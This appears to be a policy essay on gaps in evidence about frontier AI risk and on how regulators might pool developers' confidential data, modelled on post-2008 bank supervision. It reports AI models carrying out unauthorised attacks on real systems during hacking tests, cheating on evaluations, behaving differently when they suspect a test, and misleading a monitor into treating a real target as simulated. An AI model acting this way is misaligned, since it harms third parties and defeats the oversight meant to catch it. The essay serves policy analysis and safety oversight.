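In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

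AISI had given the models internet access and switched off their developers' safety filters because it wanted to see the most the models could do. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement. It had no figure for how often recent models stray outside their task under such conditions. A rising rate would have been a reason to restrict internet access or monitor each run live.

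Some of the missing evidence already existed. In January 2026, an early version of one of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during a test. The transcript was in the company's files for about seven months before anyone noticed it, and Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. After finding it in August, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter flagged the 9.2 million, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

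An earlier warning might have changed AISI's test. OpenAI disclosed a security incident on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The trouble at AISI began on 25 July, which left little time to redesign the test, so the episode does not show what AISI would have done with a warning in the spring.

AISI did not name the other five models, so outsiders cannot tell which ones stayed within the rules. Only a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's training may have worked less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions, but AISI would need detailed information about the training to find out. Such information could help governments with the questions about liability, disclosure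 and containment that The Record says these incidents have raised.

### How far Mythos advanced hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Outsiders could compare Anthropic's account of the advance in hacking with AISI's tests, but those tests provided only a partial check.

AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview showed continued improvement on separate hacking challenges and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The results therefore could not show whether the model could break into a well-defended company.

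The organisations with early access, and probably Anthropic, would know how many real flaws the model had found and how many of its reports were false alarms. Nobody appears to have had results for well-defended networks.

Both kinds of evidence would have helped in deciding how long to restrict the model. A restriction gives defenders time to fix flaws before rival models can exploit them, and that time may be short. Within weeks, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. How much defenders can fix in the time they have depends partly on how good the restricted model is at finding flaws.

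### How much AI speeds up AI research

Until November 2026, outsiders had to estimate this mostly from indirect signs. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained the problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knew how long those tasks would have to be before a company could do without human programmers. The group therefore also began to consider revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

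The research organisation METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

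Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. The group now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and names METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. The forecasters may have overreacted, since METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Even so, one inspection changed their view more than any of the public evidence they had collected.

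METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic has promised to base a decision on the missing evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already met it.

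Readers of Anthropic's own reports would have found it hard to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August stated that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, while the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A government deciding whether to slow AI development would have learned more from the private version.

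### Gaps that these events did not expose

The FSB's second question was about crises that had not happened yet. In AI, one possible source is a weakness that several developers share without knowing it. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests that the same outside supplier had built. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. If other developers bought tests from that supplier, some of those tests may have had the same fault. A developer knows its own suppliers but not who else uses them, just as banks before 2008 knew their own insurers but not who else those insurers covered.

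Developers may also share weaknesses in monitoring. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed its Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. Other companies' monitors might fail in the same way, but outsiders would need to know how they work to check.

A gap list could also cover safeguards that weaken after a model's release. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was an effective safeguard, but that users might undo it with further training. A count of the models released with this safeguard would be a poor measure of how many copies still have it.

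### Three kinds of gap

There are three kinds of gap. Some evidence exists, but its holder does not share it. Some does not exist, but someone could produce a useful figure with current techniques. For the rest, experts have not agreed on a method. The table uses the DGI's readiness score, which depends on how many of three inputs exist: an agreed method, source data and a reporting template.

| Missing evidence | Kind of gap | Likely holder | Agreed method | Source data | Template | Readiness |
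|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, computing power and AI use in research | Held but not shared | Developers | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Real flaws a model finds, and its false alarms | Held but not shared | Developers and early users | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Outside suppliers of tests | Held but not shared | Developers | Yes | Yes | No | Moderate |
| How often models act outside a test's limits | Measurable but not measured | Developers and institutes hold the transcripts | No | Yes | No | Low |
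| Hacking success against defended networks | Measurable but not measured | Nobody | No | No | No | Low |
| AI's share in faster research | No agreed method | Developers hold some of the inputs | No | Partly | No | Low |
| How a model behaves when it does not suspect a test | No agreed method | Nobody | No | No | No | Low |

The ratings are rough judgements. The fourth row is a borderline case because AISI and Anthropic began to count such actions in 2026, but in different units. AISI's episode can count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions, while Anthropic counted four incidents in seven runs. Adding the 19 actions to the four incidents would give a meaningless total. The two organisations could probably agree on a common unit in a few meetings, but negotiation cannot establish how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

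The readiness score can rise without any new data being released, a weakness that also affected the DGI's rating for digital money. If someone drafted a form tomorrow, the first three rows would move from moderate to high even if no developer released any figures. A list for AI should therefore show separately whether the intended users can obtain the data.

### A small template

Every item in the template below has a specific use, as in the FSB working group's rule for banks. The developers and figures are invented.

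| Developer | Test runs with internet access | Share of runs checked | Runs found with out-of-scope actions | Hacking tasks solved on a fixed computing budget | Research computing power (year earlier = 100) | Main outside test supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 100% | 14 | 62% | 310 | X |
| B | 5,000 | 10% | 1 | 58% | 240 | X |
| C | 12,000 | 60% | 6 | 55% | 180 | Y |
| D | 8,000 | 35% | 3 | 41% | 150 | X |

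The first three columns would help a testing institute decide how much freedom to give a model. Developer A reports the most out-of-scope actions, but it also checked every run. Its rate is 14 in 20,000, or 0.7 per thousand. Developer B checked only 500 runs and found one case, which is 2 per thousand. One case is too few to conclude that B's models behave worse, but it is a good reason to ask B to check the other 4,500 runs.

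The hacking score would help in deciding whether a model needs a restricted release. The computing power figure would help analysts separate the effect of AI on research from the effect of larger budgets. The last column shows that three of the four developers rely on supplier X, so an error in X's tests could affect all three.

Four developers and six indicators make 24 cells. Ten developers would make 60 cells a quarter, or 240 a year. If developers gave each figure for three models at three stages (in training, in internal use and after release), the quarterly total would be 540. That is still far fewer than the 3,780 figures for assets that one American bank may have to enter in its country tables each quarter.

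The number of cells is a poor guide to the work involved, however. Developers already have payroll records, computing bills and supplier contracts, and Anthropic's search shows that a company can scan a very large archive of transcripts. As with the banks, much of the work would be agreeing on definitions. Only the hacking score requires a new exercise, because someone would have to run the same test on every model.

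### Measuring without accounting standards

One objection to copying the G20 initiative is that banks report in money, while AI developers have no common unit. Even a simple test score depends on how the tester runs the test. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on computing power changed both how capable a model appeared and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. Two developers could run the same test with different limits and report scores that aren't comparable. The template therefore fixes the limit, but a single limit may understate what a well-funded attacker could do, so the template might need both a low and a high one.

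Estimates of research speed are even more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

Even METR's guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration has more than one interpretation. If progress is twice as fast as before, 80 percent of the 100 percent increase gives 1.8 times the old rate. But if several causes multiply one another, it makes more sense to take 80 percent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The difference is small here but grows with the acceleration, and if progress were ten times as fast, the two methods would give 8.2 and 6.3.

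Bank data were less tidy than this objection assumes. In 2011 the FSB noted that there was no agreed international standard for banks' disclosures and that accounting rules still differed in major ways. It still planned to write guidance on combining the figures. The G20's 2009 list also included system-wide leverage, which nobody knew how to measure. An AI list could likewise begin with simple counts and inputs, such as staff and computing power, and leave the harder problems to researchers.

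This reply is only partly reassuring, because leverage came off the G20's list in 2015 while still unmeasured. The same could easily happen to the most important AI items. In November 2025 AISI described tests for misaligned behaviour as still at an early stage, because they must establish what a model will do and not just what it can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) has since described some of the institute's methods, but they come from a single institute and are not yet a standard.

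### Learning only from the last incident

A list of missing evidence based on three events will cover the gaps those events exposed but may miss others. Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release, but never with a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It has now added such a test, and accepts that its tests probably have other gaps.

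Studying past incidents can still give useful warnings. After the July incidents, AISI built simulations of the situation and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in them before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI published the result on 28 September, two months after it detected its own incident. This is good evidence that one failure can help testers find the same kind of failure in another model, but no evidence that they would find a different kind.

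A better protection is to repeat the search. The DGI has never repeated its 2009 consultation of users, but financial crises are rare enough that it had years to update its list. Serious AI incidents have been more frequent. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed at least one within about two weeks in July and August 2026. A group could therefore review the list after each serious incident and at least once a year. It could also use invented scenarios, which the FSB's working group accepted as a reason to request data if they were plausible.

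### Indicators as targets

Once a number affects how a government treats a company, the company has a reason to improve the number. Developer B in the example could lower its count of out-of-scope actions by checking fewer runs. It could also define "out of scope" narrowly, or train its models on tasks like those in the hacking test.

Thresholds add to the temptation to word results vaguely. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from Anthropic's private risk report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nothing suggests that Anthropic falsified a figure, but a threshold at exactly two gives any company a reason to prefer "less than two". A template with fields for the estimate and its range would leave less room for this.

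AI models may respond to being tested, a problem that bank supervisors did not have. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all its tests of hacking ability. Models may also behave better when their reasoning shows that they suspect a test. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. The models may have been trained better, or they may have become better at noticing tests.

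Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of the second explanation in one recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

Researchers need to observe what a model does, because its answers about what it would do can be misleading. The same researchers recreated the July incident and added more and more information indicating to Mythos 5 that its target was a real person. When asked directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would cause harm. When they let it continue the task, however, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even after sixteen additions. A template that relied on models' answers would have recorded a clear improvement even though the behaviour had not changed.

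The template already pairs the number of cases with the share of runs checked, so a model can't easily look safe just because few runs were checked. Outsiders could also recheck a random sample of transcripts, and testers could keep some tasks secret and replace them often. Models could still recognise tests, so a low rate of bad behaviour is much weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high rate is that it is unsafe. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a high rate as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

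### Forms that go out of date

The detailed balance sheet for banks took eight years to go from the FSB's first draft to the first American reports. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by October AISI and Anthropic were comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1. A form that named particular models or tests would be out of date before negotiations on it finished.

The FSB had a similar worry about financial innovation, so its draft let authorities request some data only as needed. An AI version could have a short fixed form, like the one above, and a procedure for urgent questions. After a new kind of incident, for example, developers might have two weeks to search their transcripts for anything similar.

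This may work better for AI than for banks, which cannot easily supply details they never recorded. A transcript of a test preserves what the model wrote and did, so a developer can later search it for something nobody thought to look for at the time. Anthropic found the January incident this way in August. The procedure would depend on developers keeping their transcripts, so a rule about storage is more urgent than a perfect list of indicators.

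Searches have limits too. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Its larger search relied on an AI reviewer, which a model's reasoning might mislead as it misled the monitor. Transcripts are also not enough to determine how much AI speeds up research. METR needed eleven weeks, interviews with staff and access to internal data to produce an estimate that it still considers very uncertain, so answering that question would require regular inspections as well as a form.

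## Collecting and pooling AI developers' confidential data

Someone would need the authority to send out such a form and carry out the inspections. When the bank hub began, each supervisor already had legal power over its own banks, the supervisors had worked together on the Top 20 reports, and the BIS, which hosts the hub, belonged to central banks. The banks may have gained a little from better risk systems, but they took part mainly because they had to. In frontier AI, no authority or group of authorities has all these advantages.

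### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the broadest of the new legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement.

The office usually has to request information before it can test a model. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the office request the documents that developers must already keep, plus anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The office can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92*, in the same edition, lets the Commission appoint independent experts for these tests and request access to the model, including its source code.

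Developers that ignore a request or give misleading answers face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a hypothetical turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. A Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

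The Commission used the first of these powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In early December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, and it might open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

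A request to dozens of developers at once is the closest AI equivalent so far to the common template for banks. But the Commission may request only what it needs to enforce the Act, which might not include a quarterly series on how fast AI is speeding up research. Spain's central bank faced a similar obstacle when it wanted to use supervisory data on crypto assets for statistics.

The confidentiality rules also make it harder to track trends. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. This protects developers, but an authority that has deleted last year's answers cannot compare them with this year's or search them after a new kind of incident.

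Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers also argue the Act exempts research, and therefore the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission has the least power over what companies do with a model before they release it, which is also the stage with the least public evidence.

### American powers and Amodei's plan

Most leading Western developers are American, so an American authority would be the natural counterpart to a bank's home supervisor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has come closest to filling that role. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month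 it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

The FTC can subpoena internal emails and other records that no quarterly form would collect. But it is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, which it can detect by comparing what a company told its customers with what its staff wrote to each other. If a company describes a dangerous model honestly, the FTC may have little to pursue. Investigating a few companies also does not produce regular, comparable figures, and the FTC has no evident duty to share what it learns with the institutes that test models.

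*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed a law that would go much further. The law's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that the government could block training or releases, and that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

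Embedded evaluators matter most for finding missing evidence. They are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees', so they can look into things that nobody thought to include on a form. Anthropic has begun hosting some voluntarily, but a company can still redact what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report. A law could require evaluators to give the unredacted version to a government in confidence.

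David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If evaluators and audits cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on them, while a company with $10 million would spend half. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams needed for certification, while start-ups do not.

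This is a good argument against imposing the whole plan on every developer, but a much weaker one against collecting data from the largest, since a threshold like California's would leave out start-ups, just as the hub in Basel leaves out small banks. A drawback of the threshold is that the data would not cover small models that anyone can download and modify, which may also be dangerous.

Capture could still happen less obviously, through the definitions. The banks persuaded the FSB to merge its separate categories for non-banks, and supervisors lost detail that they later needed. AI developers know far more than officials about what their records contain, so they would have at least as much influence over a template as the banks had.

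Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had earlier argued that product liability should discipline AI companies. Lawsuits force companies to produce evidence, but usually only after someone has been harmed and one case at a time, so they are a poor way to notice that several developers have the same weakness.

It is unclear whether Congress will pass anything like Amodei's plan. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects to improve when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may resist. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe two other proposals from November, a revised federal bill called the FRONTIER Act and a Californian plan that includes independent monitors inside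 AI companies. For now the main national arrangement is an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House has considered making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

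### Rival governments and a neutral host

Domestic legal power would not be enough to pool data across borders. The supervisors in the hub inspected one another's confidentiality rules before they shared anything, and their governments were mostly allies. The leading AI developers, by contrast, are mainly in the United States and China, which regard AI as a source of economic and military strength. Trust is limited even between allies. The United States reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute before it changed its mind in October.

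China may soon restrict what its developers can share. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

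The effect on a data hub would depend on what it asked for. A foreign institute could still test a Chinese model over the internet, but it might not be able to get a copy to run on its own computers, which testers need to remove a model's safeguards or examine its inner workings. A count of incidents is probably not an export of technology, but a detailed account of how a model was trained might be. Until China adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A cautious developer may therefore prefer to send nothing.

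American policy similarly mixes openness and restriction. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and praises the White House for steps towards an incident hotline between the two countries. A hotline needs much less trust than a shared database because each government decides what to tell the other about each incident. It would also reveal much less, since neither side could count the incidents the other had not reported.

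The choice of host matters less than it may seem, because even a host that everyone accepts can only store the data safely and can't make a government hand them over. The OECD already collects developers' answers to a questionnaire, but China is not a member. The UN includes both the United States and China but has no experience of holding companies' secrets on this scale. China's central bank belongs to the BIS, but the large banks missing from the hub are probably Chinese.

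### Findings that are dangerous to store

Bank data are sensitive mainly because disclosing them could start a run, and most of the data become harmless as the bank's positions change. Some evidence about AI, however, would directly help an attacker. Events in late 2026 showed this difference.

On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind encryption standards meant for the coming decades. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. The group could check the work because Anthropic had published it. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack did not break the American standards.

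Anthropic and OpenAI reported a separate set of discoveries, about weaknesses in cryptography now in use, to the US government instead of publishing them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency wanted any further research limited to a small team working with the agency.

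Pooling unpublished weaknesses from several developers in one hub would be a mistake, because the hub would be an extremely valuable target for spies and each new member would add people who could leak its contents. The hub could instead record only that a model had found a serious weakness, when it did so, and whether anyone had fixed it. Even this record would need careful handling, because an attacker who knows that a widely used system has a flaw has reason to search much harder for it.

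In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another developer's model can find the same flaw, secrecy only delays when attackers get it, and foreign organisations that nobody warned will still be exposed.

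The strength of this argument depends on timing. Suppose defenders need six weeks to fix a flaw and a rival would take six months to find it (invented figures). Keeping the flaw secret for six weeks then does little harm and prevents attacks. Keeping it secret for a year leaves everyone who hasn't been told about the flaw unprotected for the last six months, when the rival could exploit it. Goldwasser's argument therefore supports a time limit on restricted findings, and a way to warn defenders in other countries, more than it supports putting the details in a shared database.

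### What a developer gains by reporting

Developers can learn from one another's failures. For example, developers that buy tests from the same supplier would want to know if one of them had found an error in the tests. But a developer that reports its failures gives its rivals useful information and may get nothing back.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma over slowing down, which no company can risk doing alone. Data sharing can create the same dilemma. Suppose each of two developers gains 3 points from seeing the other's records of failures and loses 1 point by revealing its own.

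| Invented payoffs | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A 2, B 2 | A −1, B 3 |
| **A withholds** | A 3, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

A and B each do better by withholding their data, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and get nothing, although both would have been better off if both had shared.

One remedy is reciprocity, which lets only developers that share their data see the pooled data. If B shares, A then gets 2 points by sharing and 0 by withholding, so A does better to share. The bank supervisors appear to have adopted a similar rule for themselves. Reciprocity works only if developers gain more from seeing the pooled data than they lose by disclosing their own. If each loses 4 points by disclosing, sharing leaves each with −1 even under reciprocity, and only a legal duty will get them to share.

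Some items on a list of AI gaps are probably much more sensitive than others. Naming a test supplier does a developer little harm, but revealing details of how AI speeds up research may do a great deal, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting them. A voluntary scheme would therefore tend to collect the less sensitive items and miss the details about research, which changed forecasters' minds most.

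Companies also have reason to fear punishment for what they report. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents, and both now face questions from the European Commission and the FTC. Regulators can hardly ignore evidence that a company broke the law, but if honest reports regularly lead to investigations, companies will search their transcripts less thoroughly. A law could punish failure to report an incident more heavily than the incident itself. Another option is to separate the unit that pools the data from the officials who impose fines, though those officials would then lose useful evidence.

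Some objections confuse a confidential report with a public one. A post on a law faculty blog at the University of Oxford (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish the two. Its author accepts trade secrecy as a serious reason against publication, which can help competitors copy a system. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse a regulator whose staff must keep the information secret. It still matters, because a regulator can leak or suffer a break-in, and training methods are worth far more to a rival than a bank's list of counterparties.

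There are signs that developers would accept more than they do now. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. Any agreement to slow development would need figures about each company that the others could trust, and confidential reporting is one way to provide them.

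### Starting before the form is finished

The full bank template took about a decade to go from first draft to reporting in every participating jurisdiction. On the same timetable, a frontier AI programme that began in January 2027 would be complete around 2037. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the meeting of AI and politics to hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a day to say hello. The comparison fits the template's slow rollout, but supervisors can move faster.

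Supervisors began Top 20 reporting the month after Lehman Brothers collapsed, without waiting for a treaty, a permanent host or perfect definitions. They could start quickly because they had the monoline table to copy and a narrow question that each could put to its own banks.

The Commission sent its first requests 22 days after its powers took effect, which shows that an authority can move at a similar speed in AI. Testing institutes could also begin with a few questions that need little negotiation. They might ask each developer which outside companies supply its tests, whether it has found a model acting outside a test's limits in the past year, and how many of its transcripts it searched.

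AI developers' answers would be rough. Most of the Top 20 banks had lasting trouble checking their data, even though they had more experience of reporting to supervisors than AI developers have. A tester could use a rough answer as a reason to ask more questions, but should not treat a change between quarters as a trend until the definitions stopped changing.

AI lacks a comparable group of willing supervisors. The American authorities helped lead the work in 2008, and an AI version without them would have to rely on the Commission's powers and the companies' goodwill. If American officials wanted to take part, there is no technical reason a first round of questions should take more than a few months.

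### Three ways to organise it

The three designs below differ mainly in who sees figures on individual developers.

| Design | Who collects | Who sees company data | What others see | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20-style programme | National governments | Each government, for its own developers | Published national figures | Possible |
| Club of AI institutes | Each institute or regulator | Members | Warnings and joint findings | Unlikely at first |
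| Hub for a science panel | Participating authorities, through a host | Authorities and hub staff | Aggregated reports to the panel, which publishes its conclusions | Only if China's authorities join |

A G20-style programme would be best at agreeing on definitions and producing statistics. It could produce a common definition of a serious incident, for example, and figures on how companies and households use AI. Statistical offices can collect much of the data for these figures from users, without asking developers. The G20 also includes both the United States and China, and Britain, which has its own AI testing institute, is due to hold the presidency in 2027. VandeHei and Allen mention that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

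A G20 initiative modelled on the DGI would be much worse at obtaining developers' secrets than at identifying missing evidence. The DGI could not compel governments to publish even ordinary statistics. Most G20 members have no frontier developer, so they could promise a lot without giving anything up, while the two that matter promised little. Agreement would also be hard to reach. If each of the 21 members had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the same invented figure as in the bank hub example, all of them would accept it only 34 percent of the time.

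**A small club** could include the American and British institutes and the EU's AI Office. With three members, the same assumption gives an 86 percent chance that all of them would agree. The members could exchange named records, warn one another before running a risky test, and find out whether several developers depend on one supplier. This design is the most like the Top 20 group and could start soonest.

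Its weakness is that the members have very different powers. The Commission can compel developers to answer, while the two institutes depend on agreements. The Commission may also struggle to share what it learns. The confidentiality rules, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allow exchanges with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have signed a suitable arrangement, and it is doubtful whether a testing institute counts as one. The American and British governments might have to name another body or negotiate a separate agreement.

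The club would probably lack data from Chinese developers, except where the Commission could demand answers about models sold in Europe. Most of the club's developers would be American, so a change in US policy could suddenly cut off most of the data. The hub would also lose a country's bank data if that country's supervisor left, but no single country supplies most of the hub's banks.

**A hub for a science panel** would address a complaint in both international assessments, that they have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Authorities would pool figures on named developers, and hub staff would prepare aggregated reports for the UN's AI panel or the *International AI Safety Report*. The EU's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office, is a partial precedent. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer when the panel needs it for its work (European Commission).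 The UN panel has no such right.

Aggregation protects AI developers less well than banks because there are so few developers. Suppose three developers use 50, 30 and 20 units of computing power for research, and the hub reports only the total of 100. If the second has published its figure, the first can subtract that and its own 50 from the total and learn that the third uses 20. Statistical offices often withhold a total when too few companies contribute to it or one company dominates it. Under such a rule, the hub might have to withhold many of its most interesting figures.

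It would help if the hub gave the panel ranges and carefully worded findings. For example, the hub could report that most of the reporting developers use the same test supplier without naming the supplier or the developers. That would be more useful than the aggregates the IMF receives on banks. But the panel could not search the records itself, so hub staff would have to think to look for the pattern. Panel members would also have to endorse conclusions they could not fully check, and readers could check even less.

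An aggregated report is also poorly suited to emergencies. If one developer's models start to escape from their tests, an average across ten developers may barely change, and the testers and regulators who can act on that developer are the ones who need to know. The panel would learn more from studying slower trends, such as whether incidents are becoming more common or AI is doing more of the research. It would need several years of comparable figures to do this, which authorities would first have to collect and keep.
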